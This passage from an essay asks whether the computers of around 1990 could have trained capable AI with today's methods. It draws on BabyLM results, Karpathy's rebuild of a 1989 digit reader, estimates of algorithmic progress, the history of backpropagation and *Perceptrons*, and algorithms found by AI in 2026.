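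Since 2023, researchers have used a yearly contest called BabyLM to test how well today's methods learn from small amounts of text. Teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. They can choose their own text or use the organisers' collection, which is mainly conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and an encyclopedia in simple English. At first, teams could train on the text as many times as they liked, but since 2025 the organisers have limited them to about ten passes, because children don't hear everything they are told hundreds of times.

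The models have learned grammar quite well. The main test uses 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and measures how often a model assigns the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best model they reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and a group of people who pool their answers scores 96%.

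Models did worse on harder points of grammar. To turn "The boy who is talking is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, not the first. The choice depends on the sentence's structure rather than its word order. Bazin and colleagues found that a model like GPT-2 did barely better than chance at forming questions, whether it was trained on 10 million or 50 million words. They also found no consistent advantage in training on speech to children rather than on Wikipedia, which suggests that the models don't learn the way children do.

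Grammar is also only a small part of intelligence. In a 2026 entry, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, the better of two new models scored 78% on grammar after training on 100 million words, but only 55% on a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing gives 50%. The paper also reports 22% on a test that asks which objects are in which box after a series of moves, where guessing gives 20%.

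Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report a more serious gap: models trained on so few words don't reliably develop the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Larger language models have this ability, and it is a large part of what makes them general. The paper cites earlier research in which the mechanism behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, several times as many as IBM's whole collection contained. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, still list this problem as an open question.

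Progress has also been slow at the 100-million-word level. The 2025 winner on language tasks averaged 58.4, while a version of GPT-BERT, which had won the year before, averaged 63.0. The models that also learned from pictures did no better than the organisers' own, and children who are born blind learn to talk too. Both facts count against some people's suggestion that children need fewer words because they can see what others are talking about.

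Computers of 1990 could have trained these small models. The organisers' 2025 version of GPT-BERT for 10 million words has about 31 million parameters and took about 3 × 10^16 FLOP by the formula above. A 1990 supercomputer running at full speed would have needed almost exactly a year to do this. The larger version took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 37 years on one such machine. A well-funded laboratory in 1990 with today's methods could therefore have built a program that judged most simple sentences correctly but had almost no knowledge of the world.

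A better learning method might get much more out of the same words, since children do. But children may also use far more calculation than these programs. Choshen and colleagues don't limit computing in the contest, partly because by some estimates the entries are unlikely to use more than a child has available. At Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in its first five years, over 100,000 times the amount used to train the larger GPT-BERT. Much of that goes into seeing and moving, and nobody knows how much helps with language. If children need few words because they do so much calculation, a program that copied them could have learned from the text of the 1980s, but a 1990 supercomputer would have needed about 5 million years to train it.

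## Whether today's methods work on old-sized computers

The estimate that BlueGene/L could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 in about a week assumes that today's methods save as much calculation on an old machine as on a new one. Researchers can test this kind of assumption by applying modern knowledge to a network, dataset or computing budget of the size used in the past.

### A digit reader from 1989

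In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small grayscale images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 102 of the 2,007 images it had not seen before, about 5%.

In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt this network as closely as he could. The original pictures seem to be lost, so he shrank pictures from a later collection to the same size, and he guessed some details that LeCun's paper leaves out. His laptop trained the copy in about 90 seconds. He then tried to improve it with what people had learned in the 33 years since the original, making a series of cumulative changes without enlarging the network or adding more pictures.

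| Version | Error rate | Misread pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's network, 1989 | 5.00% | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 4.09% | 82 |
| New way of scoring mistakes during training | 4.38% | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 3.59% | 72 |
| Pictures shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19% | 43 |
| Units switched off at random, and rectified linear units | 1.59% | 32 |

The new scoring let the network fit the training pictures perfectly but made it slightly worse on new ones. AdamW more than made up for this. Most of the remaining gain came from shifting the pictures and randomly switching off parts of the network, both of which help stop it from memorising its examples. The rectified linear unit made little difference by itself, so discovering it early might have helped the small networks of the 1980s less than it helped the large ones of 2012.

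Together, the modern methods removed about 60% of the mistakes, but training ran almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly twelve days on the Sun. More data helped less. Training on 50,000 pictures instead of 7,291 gave an error rate of 2.74% with the old methods and 1.25% with the modern ones.

Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. A small transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) did worse than LeCun's design at the same size, and many other well-known inventions matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

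By Karpathy's figures for the network, the original training took about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, which a 1990 supercomputer could have done in about a minute. In three days it could have done 4,000 times as much. So LeCun's group could have made progress with better methods on the same workstation or with faster hardware. But the modern methods only made a fairly good digit reader better at reading digits.

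### How researchers measure better methods

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in language models by how much less training compute a new method needs to match an old one. If an old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 10^19, the new method is ten times more efficient. They call this factor the compute-equivalent gain.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used data on hundreds of past models to estimate how performance depended on compute and date. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, methods become about 22,000 times more efficient in ten years. If this held for computers of every size, a 1990 supercomputer using the methods of the early 2020s would have matched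 about 22,000 such machines using the methods of ten years earlier.

But this figure comes from models that different teams trained with different budgets, not from a controlled experiment. The later models usually used far more compute, so it is hard to separate the effects of better methods and scale. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the estimate's first author, admits that it assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. According to one critic, Parker Whitfill, this assumption could have made the growth rate look up to nine times too fast.

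Ho still thinks progress is fast. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. That guess includes gains from better data and from the extra training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern part at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score.

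Most of the parts mattered surprisingly little. A newer way of representing the order of words made training 1.44 times as efficient, and replacing the older rule with AdamW made it 1.67 times as efficient. The biggest gain, 1.87 times, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a sensible range. Common ways of lowering the learning rate during training differed by less than 5%.

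The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four modern parts at once, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold loss implied by replacing each part separately. They compare replacing a single part to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

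Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced in language models. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer can look back directly at any earlier token within its range. They trained both kinds at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as efficient at a better level, which took more compute.

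A simple example with invented numbers shows how an advantage can grow like this. No model can predict text perfectly, so there is a minimum error that even the best one can't get below. Let E be the error above that minimum, and C the training compute. Suppose that

- with the old method, E = (C / 10^16)^−0.04
- with the new method, E = (C / 10^16)^−0.07.

At 10^16 FLOP, both methods give an error of E = 1, so the new one has no advantage. At 10^23 FLOP, the old method gives E = (10^7)^−0.04 = 10^−0.28, or about 0.52. The new method reaches the same error when (C / 10^16)^0.07 = 10^0.28, which means C / 10^16 = 10^4. It therefore needs only C = 10^20 FLOP, one-thousandth of the compute.

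| Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method for the same error | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10^16 | none |
| 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 7-fold |
| 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^18 | 52-fold |
| 10^23 | 10^20 | 1,000-fold |

Below 10^16 FLOP, the new method would be worse, so a researcher who tried it on a small computer would have had good reason to give it up.

The real curves are less extreme. Formulas that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their results put the transformer at about 7 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10^16 FLOP and about 650 times at 10^23. The transformer would be about 10 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the amount of computation a 1990 supercomputer could do in a year.

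Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else together contributes only 2.6. At 10^16 FLOP the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

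These totals for large models are very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter either way moves the estimate from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and almost 36,000. The LSTMs may also have done worse than they could have, because little research has been published on how to scale them up. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data.

The result for small budgets is more reliable because it doesn't depend on extending the curves so far, and it is the one that matters for 1990. It suggests that today's methods would have helped a 1990 laboratory much less than the 22,000-fold figure implies. But researchers in 1990 didn't have LSTMs, so the gain over the methods they used would have been larger than 20-fold.

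Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses these results to explain the fast rate that Ho and colleagues found. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained bigger ones until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale, a statistician who compared the later models with LSTMs would record a tenfold improvement in methods after 2018, even though the method had not changed. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the learning method since the transformer add up to less than a factor of ten.

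Byrnes takes this as some evidence that once people start using an approach, they get close to its best possible efficiency quite quickly. If he is right, refining today's methods probably wouldn't be enough to fit an AGI onto a 1990 computer. That would take a different approach, which Byrnes expects AGI to require.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that even more of the progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Later papers found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP in one case and a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP in another, and both gains grew with compute.

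The Forethought article also explains why faster computers make good ideas easier to notice. Even a badly built transformer would be obviously better than an LSTM with today's compute budgets, but with a small budget the advantage might be no bigger than the effect of careful tuning. This makes Shulman's point about experiments more specific, since some ideas look valuable only to people who already have a lot of compute.

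### What made GPT-2 cheaper

Karpathy, in a statement quoted by Willison, reported that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold. That figure combines the effects of changes in hardware, methods and data. By March 2026, according to the *nanochat* project page, a contributor had cut the cost further, from $73 to about $48, bringing the total reduction to roughly 900-fold.

Lower chip prices explain only a little of the 600-fold reduction. Karpathy gives $8 an hour for each of OpenAI's chips, and his own cost about $3, so the hourly price fell by a factor of about 2.7. The number of chip-hours fell about 220-fold, from 5,376 to 24. His chips were also much faster than OpenAI's, so the drop in chip-hours reflects both better hardware and better methods.

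Comparing the amount of calculation used in training, rather than its cost, better isolates the effect of improved methods and data. Dynomight's figure for GPT-2 implies that they cut the calculation by a factor of 23, while the lower figure from Karpathy's account of OpenAI's run implies a factor of only eight. The rest of the reduction in cost came from cheaper and faster chips and from programs that used them more efficiently.

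Byrnes splits the factor of 600 in more detail. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better use of the chips 2.5, better learning methods 5 and better training text 8. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, and he says that he isn't an expert on this and didn't check the details. The last two reduce the amount of calculation by a combined factor of 40, which is higher than either figure from comparing FLOP.

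He is probably right that data mattered a lot. In March 2026, switching to a different collection of text cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 without any other listed change. In a larger experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) took one publicly known training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of them, and measured performance on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient, while better text over the same period made it 12 times as efficient.

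Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold gain, but the yearly rate they give for both changes together, 1.57-fold, compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. The improvements seem to overlap, as in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

They also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. In their view, it helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, because big networks tend to fail in ways that small ones don't. A laboratory in 1990 could not have trained a network large enough to benefit from most of this work.

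It is less clear how much of the gain from better text was available to a 1990 laboratory. Much of the gain came from choosing the most useful pages from an enormous supply of web text, which didn't exist yet. But newspapers and encyclopedias had already been edited, so IBM's 583 million words may have been cleaner than the web pages used for GPT-2. Even with all these improvements, the nanochat page compares the best model here to a kindergartener.

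### Language models on vintage computers

Hobbyists and small companies have recently run modern language models on old computers. In *Running Llama on Windows 98*, EXO Labs reports running several on a personal computer with 128 megabytes of memory and a Pentium II, a processor from the late 1990s. The models had the same design as Meta's Llama 2, and the company adapted a short program by Karpathy to run them.

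TechSpot's *LLaMA language model tamed by ancient Windows 98 computer with 128MB RAM* reports that the computer wrote a coherent story on command. A model with 260,000 parameters produced 39 tokens per second on it, and one with 15 million parameters produced about one token per second.

Yeo (2025) ran the same kind of model under MS-DOS on even older machines. On a 66-megahertz 486, an ordinary personal computer of the early 1990s, the 260,000-parameter model produced about two tokens per second. The company SupraLabs reports that a user ran its 50-million-parameter model on a 1-gigahertz Athlon, which the company dates to 1999. The model produced 1.3 tokens per second, and the user found its output "somewhat silly and inconsistent".

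These machines only ran models that people had trained on modern hardware. In *ATTN/11* (2026), the pseudonymous programmer dbrll describes training a transformer directly on a PDP-11/34A, a minicomputer of the 1970s. The model has 1,216 parameters and learns to reverse a row of eight digits. After five and a half minutes of training, it got all ten of its test rows right. The program used about 19 kilobytes of memory.

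The programmer's first version would have needed about six and a half hours to train on the PDP-11. Choosing a separate learning rate for each part of the network cut this to two and a half hours. Rewriting the program in the machine's own instructions, with whole-number arithmetic instead of decimals, accounted for most of the remaining speedup. The final version is about 70 times as fast as the first on the same hardware, so careful programming can make up for a lot of missing hardware speed on a task this small.

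Such demonstrations support the claim that 1970s machines could have trained a transformer and that a 1990s personal computer could have run a program that wrote simple stories. They do not support the stronger claim that computers were ready for AI decades ago and only ideas were missing.

A 1990 supercomputer could probably have trained such a program as well. Training a 15-million-parameter model on about 12 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio used in nanochat's run, takes about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, or half a year on that machine at full speed. It could then have run the model at about 30 tokens per second.

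But small models stay coherent because their tasks are narrow. Hackaday's *Modern AI On Vintage Hardware* (2025) notes that even a tiny model can perform well if its training and task are narrow enough. The story models can't answer questions about history or write a working computer program. Reversing eight digits is narrower still, and a programmer could have made the PDP-11 do it in a few lines of ordinary code. The exercise is interesting because the network learned the rule from examples, but it gives no reason to think the same machine could have learned much more.

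The old machines also ran larger models much more slowly. From partial tests, EXO Labs estimated that a one-billion-parameter version of Llama would produce 0.0093 tokens per second on the Pentium II, or about one every 108 seconds. At that rate, a 200-token reply would take about six hours. That model is small by present standards and far from being an AGI.

Karpathy's small story models also depended on large models for their training data. He trained them on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that researchers had generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People in 1990 could have used real children's books instead, but they would have had to collect or write enough suitable text themselves.

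Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's article gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Training DistilBERT took only 3% of the compute used for BERT, but developers had to train BERT first. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason small models have improved so quickly.

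This makes today's small models better evidence that old computers could have run such models than that they could have trained them. If distillation explains most of the models' ability, an old computer could run them only because much bigger computers had already done most of the training. A laboratory in 1990 would have had no large model to distill, so it would have needed a way to train equally good small models without one, if that is possible.

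## Whether the missing ideas could have been found sooner

Backpropagation is the best test of whether the missing ideas could have been found sooner. Almost every neural network since 1986 has depended on it, and the paper that popularised it came at least sixteen years after somebody first worked out the same calculation. If people could have used it in 1970 or earlier, at least one of the missing ideas was available long before the computers of 1988.

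### What backpropagation does

Backpropagation works out how much each connection strength in a network contributed to the error. For example, a tiny network with two connections in a row might multiply an input of 2 by a strength a = 0.5, which gives 1, and then multiply that by a strength b = 3, which gives an output of 3. If the right answer was 1, the error is (3 − 1)² = 4, since engineers often measure it as the square of the difference.

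1. Run the network forwards and keep the intermediate results, 1 and 3.
2. Start at the output. The slope of a square is twice the difference, so a small rise in the output raises the error 4 times as much.
3. The output rises by 1 for each unit added to b, because the middle value is 1. The slope for b is therefore 4 × 1 = 4.
4. The middle value acts on the output through b, so its slope is 4 × 3 = 12.
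5. The middle value rises by 2 for each unit added to a, because the input is 2. The slope for a is 12 × 2 = 24.
6. Lower each strength by a small part of its slope, say a hundredth. Now a = 0.26 and b = 2.96, the output is 1.54, and the error has dropped from 4 to 0.29.

In a bigger network, every connection further back can reuse the 12 from step 4, so a single backward pass is enough for millions of connections. The calculation uses the chain rule, which Leibniz knew in the 17th century.

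But the procedure needs units whose output changes smoothly, and the threshold units of Widrow and Rosenblatt jump from −1 to +1. If you slightly change a connection to such a unit, the output usually stays the same, so the slope is zero and there is nothing to pass back. Rosenblatt's 1962 book describes a "back-propagating" way of correcting errors, but with threshold units he had to leave part of it to chance. The missing step was to replace the jump with a smooth curve.

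### Found and ignored

By about 1960, aerospace engineers such as Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson were using a version of the backward calculation to plan flight paths. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described it for computer programs in general, in order to study how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. His thesis was in Finnish and was not about neural networks.

Paul Werbos had already realised that the method could train networks with several layers when he used it in his 1974 Harvard thesis to fit forecasting models in the social sciences. In an interview for the book *Talking Nets* (1998), he recalls taking the idea, including the use of smooth units, to Minsky in the early 1970s. He says Minsky replied that biologists held neurons to be all-or-nothing, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who said otherwise.

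David Parker, Yann LeCun and David Rumelhart each rediscovered the method in the first half of the 1980s. Even Hinton was unimpressed when Rumelhart explained it to him, according to the journalist Cade Metz in *Genius Makers* (2021). He objected that units which start out identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical. Rumelhart solved this by suggesting that they start with random connection strengths.

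Hinton has since said that he never claimed to have invented backpropagation, only to have shown that it could learn interesting internal representations. In one demonstration in the 1986 paper, a network learned from 100 statements about who was whose aunt, father and so on in two invented families with 24 members in total. The statements didn't mention generation or nationality, but some of the network's units came to represent them because that helped it complete the statements.

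Today this looks like a miniature language model, but few people in the 1980s could have seen it that way. Wright recalls assuming in 1983, like most people in AI, that a person would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine before it could use them well.

Hardware apparently did not hold back small networks. LeCun's 1989 digit reader took about 6 × 10^10 FLOP to train. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of 1964, could do around a million FLOP/s on ordinary programs, so it could have finished the training in about 17 hours. A digit reader would already have been useful, because the American post office had introduced zip codes in 1963. Somebody would have had to scan thousands of handwritten digits, which was slow but possible, and to think of LeCun's layout, which applies one small detector across the whole picture. They would also have needed many training runs on a machine that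 cost millions of dollars.

A determined group could therefore probably have built a useful neural network about twenty years earlier, though it would only have read digits. This is the best case I know of for the claim that the missing ideas could have been found sooner.

### Did *Perceptrons* cause the delay?

*Perceptrons* (1969) is usually blamed for the lost years. In it, Minsky and Papert proved limits on what networks with one adjustable layer can do. For example, they showed that to tell whether the number of black dots in a picture is odd, such a network needs at least one input detector that covers every dot at once, which defeats the purpose of combining many small detectors.

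Minsky and Papert's proofs are correct, but they don't cover networks that learn in several layers. The two men offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to several layers was sterile, and they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgment.

Many neural network researchers of the 1980s blamed Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* for killing their field. In the 1988 edition, Minsky and Papert answered that progress had already more or less stopped for lack of adequate theory. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in a 1996 study of the controversy that the proofs left plenty of room for interpretation, and that people came to read them as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI was by then winning the positions and funding.

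The dates suggest that Minsky and Papert's book was less responsible for researchers leaving neural networks than their critics claim. Widrow's group had moved to signal processing well before the book appeared in 1969, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned from learning machines to a reasoning robot by 1966. Drafts of the book's arguments were circulating by then, so the dates don't rule out its influence. The book also did not stop the work everywhere. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima went on to build the many-layered network that LeCun's layout resembles.

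*Perceptrons* probably set American researchers back some years by making a hard problem look settled, but it can't explain the whole delay until 1986. Minsky objected to Werbos's idea on biological grounds, and nobody who ignored the book made backpropagation work on neural networks before then either.

### From Shannon to scaling laws

Backpropagation was one of several ideas on the way to today's language models, and the others did not all wait for the same thing.

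| Year | Idea | What was lacking besides the idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Shannon predicts text from the letters or words just before | Computers and digital text |
| 1990 | Elman trains a recurrent network to predict the next word | Almost nothing for his experiment; computing and text for real English |
| 1997 | The LSTM carries information over long stretches | Nothing for its test problems; fast chips and data for speech and translation |
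| 2017 | The transformer looks back at all earlier tokens directly | Enough computing, until about the 2010s |
| 2020 | Scaling laws predict the gain from a bigger model | Large training runs to measure |

In Shannon's case, the missing piece was clearly the machines. He picked a word in a printed book, opened the book elsewhere, read until he met the same word and wrote down the one that followed. He stopped at pairs of words because the labour of the next stage "becomes enormous".

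In a different case, Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network on short invented sentences with a vocabulary of 29 words. Such a network feeds its previous state back into itself, so it has some memory of what came before. Elman's network sorted nouns from verbs without being given those categories. MIT FutureTech treats the thirty years before Elman as a wait for the means to connect neural networks with text prediction. But by my rough count of the network's connections, his run took only about 3 × 10^10 FLOP, which the CDC 6600 could have done in a working day, so he had needed backpropagation rather than a faster computer.

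Elman's kind of network forgets quickly. If each step back in time halves the correction, only a millionth is left after 20 steps, and the network can't learn that a word depends on another 20 words earlier. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in a 1991 thesis. In 1997 he and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published a remedy, the LSTM, whose memory cells can pass their contents on unchanged. It solved artificial puzzles on the computers of the day, but big companies didn't adopt it for speech and translation until the 2010s.

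The transformer needed much more computation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) puts the training of its smaller model at 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. That would have taken 110 years on a 1990 supercomputer. The transformer's advantage would have been easy to miss at the sizes people could have tested in 1990.

Of the missing ideas, scaling laws depended most on hardware. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that each tenfold increase in training compute lowered a language model's prediction error by about a tenth, and that some of their trends held over more than seven powers of ten. A laboratory that could vary its compute only a hundredfold would have seen the error fall by about a fifth and would have had no grounds for expecting the trend to continue. Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs fitted similar curves in 1993 to predict how well small classifiers would do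 with more examples, but over a much narrower range.

FutureTech's argument that ideas follow compute therefore fits the later steps much better than the earlier ones.

### Did the key ideas exist by 1991?

Schmidhuber dates most of the important ideas earlier than other people do. In *Deep Learning: Our Miraculous Year 1990–1991* (2019), he argues that his group in Munich published the basis of much of modern deep learning in about twelve months. His list includes Hochreiter's analysis, a way to train very deep networks one level at a time, and an early form of distillation.

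He also claims a forerunner of the transformer, and the mathematics supports him up to a point. For each earlier token i, a transformer computes two lists of numbers, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. For the current token it computes a query q. It then adds up the values, with more weight on those whose keys match the query. In the simplest version,

output = Σ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ.

Schmidhuber's 1991 network computed essentially this sum, as he, Imanol Schlag and Kazuki Irie showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). The 2017 transformer also exaggerates the differences between good and bad matches, makes many such comparisons in parallel and stacks these operations in layers, and those additions matter in practice.

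The replies to Schmidhuber have mostly been about credit. LeCun told the *New York Times* in 2016 that Schmidhuber kept claiming credit he didn't deserve. Ian Goodfellow, who introduced a well-known method in which two networks compete, said that Schmidhuber's earlier competing networks worked differently. Hinton's remark that he had only shown what backpropagation could do was also a reply to Schmidhuber. These disputes reflect a disagreement about whether an idea exists once someone publishes the equation, or only once someone shows that it does something useful.

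Who deserves the credit hardly matters for the late-1980s claim. If Schmidhuber is entirely right, most of the ideas were in print by 1991, but impressive results still took about twenty more years. He himself attributes the gap to the price of computing.

In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group trained large networks on graphics processors to read handwritten digits. They needed no new learning method. With plain backpropagation and slightly distorted copies of the training pictures, they got the error rate on a standard test down to 0.35%, a record at the time. This is good evidence that ideas were not all that was missing, and the case is stronger if one accepts Schmidhuber's claims about 1991.

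### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, "not because the idea is superior to alternative research directions".

Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades because ordinary processors suited other kinds of programs better. An ordinary processor is good at running a small piece of code repeatedly, which suits if-then rules and payrolls. A neural network has to fetch every one of its connection strengths to produce a single output, so an ordinary processor spends much of its time waiting for memory. Graphics processors, designed for video games, do thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks very well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats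 in video stills. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics processors.

The fast Fourier transform is an older example. Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out a form of it around 1805 to calculate the orbits of asteroids, but never published it. For a dozen observations worked by hand, the method saves a few hours. James Cooley and John Tukey rediscovered the method in 1965, when computers could run it on thousands of measurements, and it spread almost immediately.

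Hooker worries that better ideas than neural networks may be losing today because they run badly on today's chips. A superior method might have been available in 1988, which would support the ideas view. However, the hardware of the time favoured compact programs that ran well on small serial machines, so a route to AGI that suited those machines would have had an advantage. Researchers had thirty years and plenty of encouragement to look for one, and I take their failure to find it as modest evidence that none existed.

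### Do ideas arrive when they are due?

The rediscoveries of backpropagation fit a common pattern. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They concluded that an invention becomes almost inevitable once the culture contains its ingredients. Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal case and that many apparent exceptions are cases in which one person made the discovery shortly before someone else would have.

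If this is right, the discovery claim is in trouble. An idea that nobody had by 1990 probably lacked some ingredient.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed why that doesn't quite follow. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The chance that all of them miss a particular apple is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. Price compared the result with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton and Elinor Barber had collected.

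| Times found | Expected apples | Merton and Barber's count |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 368 | unknown |
| Once | 368 | not counted |
| Twice | 184 | 179 |
| Three times | 61 | 51 |
| Four times | 15 | 17 |

Price chose the numbers of apples and people, so the close fit doesn't prove much. But his model shows that people could make hundreds of multiple discoveries and still all miss hundreds of other ideas that were ready to be found.

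People have missed some ideas for a very long time. In 1733 the Englishman John Kay patented the flying shuttle. Weavers had always passed the thread across the loom by hand, and wide cloth needed two weavers. Kay put the shuttle, which carries the thread, on a track so that one weaver could knock it back and forth by pulling a cord. The historian Anton Howes points out that Kay added little more than wood and string to a craft that millions of skilled people had practised for about 5,000 years, and that any of them could have profited from the change.

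Far more weavers had far longer to think of the flying shuttle before John Kay invented it in 1733, so AI researchers could have missed a workable idea in about 35 years. But Kay could test his idea on an ordinary loom and see at once that it worked. Nobody in 1988 could have tested a transformer at a useful size.

### Algorithms that AI found in 2026

Until recently one could only guess how many good ideas experts had overlooked in computer science. In 2026 AI systems found several.

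3-SAT is a standard puzzle in which you choose yes or no for each of n variables to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The best methods had brought this down to about 1.307^n, and for twenty years the improvements had been in the fourth decimal place or beyond. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, according to which the time must grow like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, whatever the method.

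OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent in the new method's running time grows roughly like n × log log n / √(log n), which is smaller than cn for any positive constant c once n is large enough.

Experts had generally not expected this. Fortnow had written in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident of such complexity assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Paturi told AFP that he was surprised (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026), but Ryan Williams of MIT, a longtime public sceptic, felt vindicated.

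The proof also does not seem to have needed mathematics that was unavailable in 1999. Researchers posted simpler versions within days. A month later, according to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published *An elementary refutation of ETH*, an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. The idea was harder to find than their proof suggests, because Mazor and Pass already knew that a proof existed, which helps a great deal, and they used ChatGPT extensively.

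The other case is linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the most profitable mix of products from a given stock of materials. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 how to solve it efficiently, but the number of arithmetic steps in his method grows with the number of digits in the data. Mathematicians wanted a method whose step count depends only on the size of the problem. OpenAI released one in November, 47 years after Khachiyan's result, along with a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the number of edges one must follow between the corners of a many-dimensional shape. Huiberts calls these the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

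People had looked hard for these answers. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration on the Hirsch problem in 2010, which failed to settle it. More computer experiments would hardly have helped, since the smallest counterexample from the new construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to a figure an AI gave Huiberts.

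So experts can miss a possible algorithm for decades, which clearly supports the discovery claim, but the savings may not help old computers at all. If the unstated constant in the 3-SAT formula is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the new method becomes faster than the old record only at about 10^168 variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The fast Fourier transform is a similar case. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut the number of steps in the transform from n × log n to about n × √(log n), and has also proved that methods of this general type can do no better. For a million measurements, that would mean 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million, if each step takes the same time. This gain, after sixty years, is tiny compared with the 50,000-fold saving from the original method.

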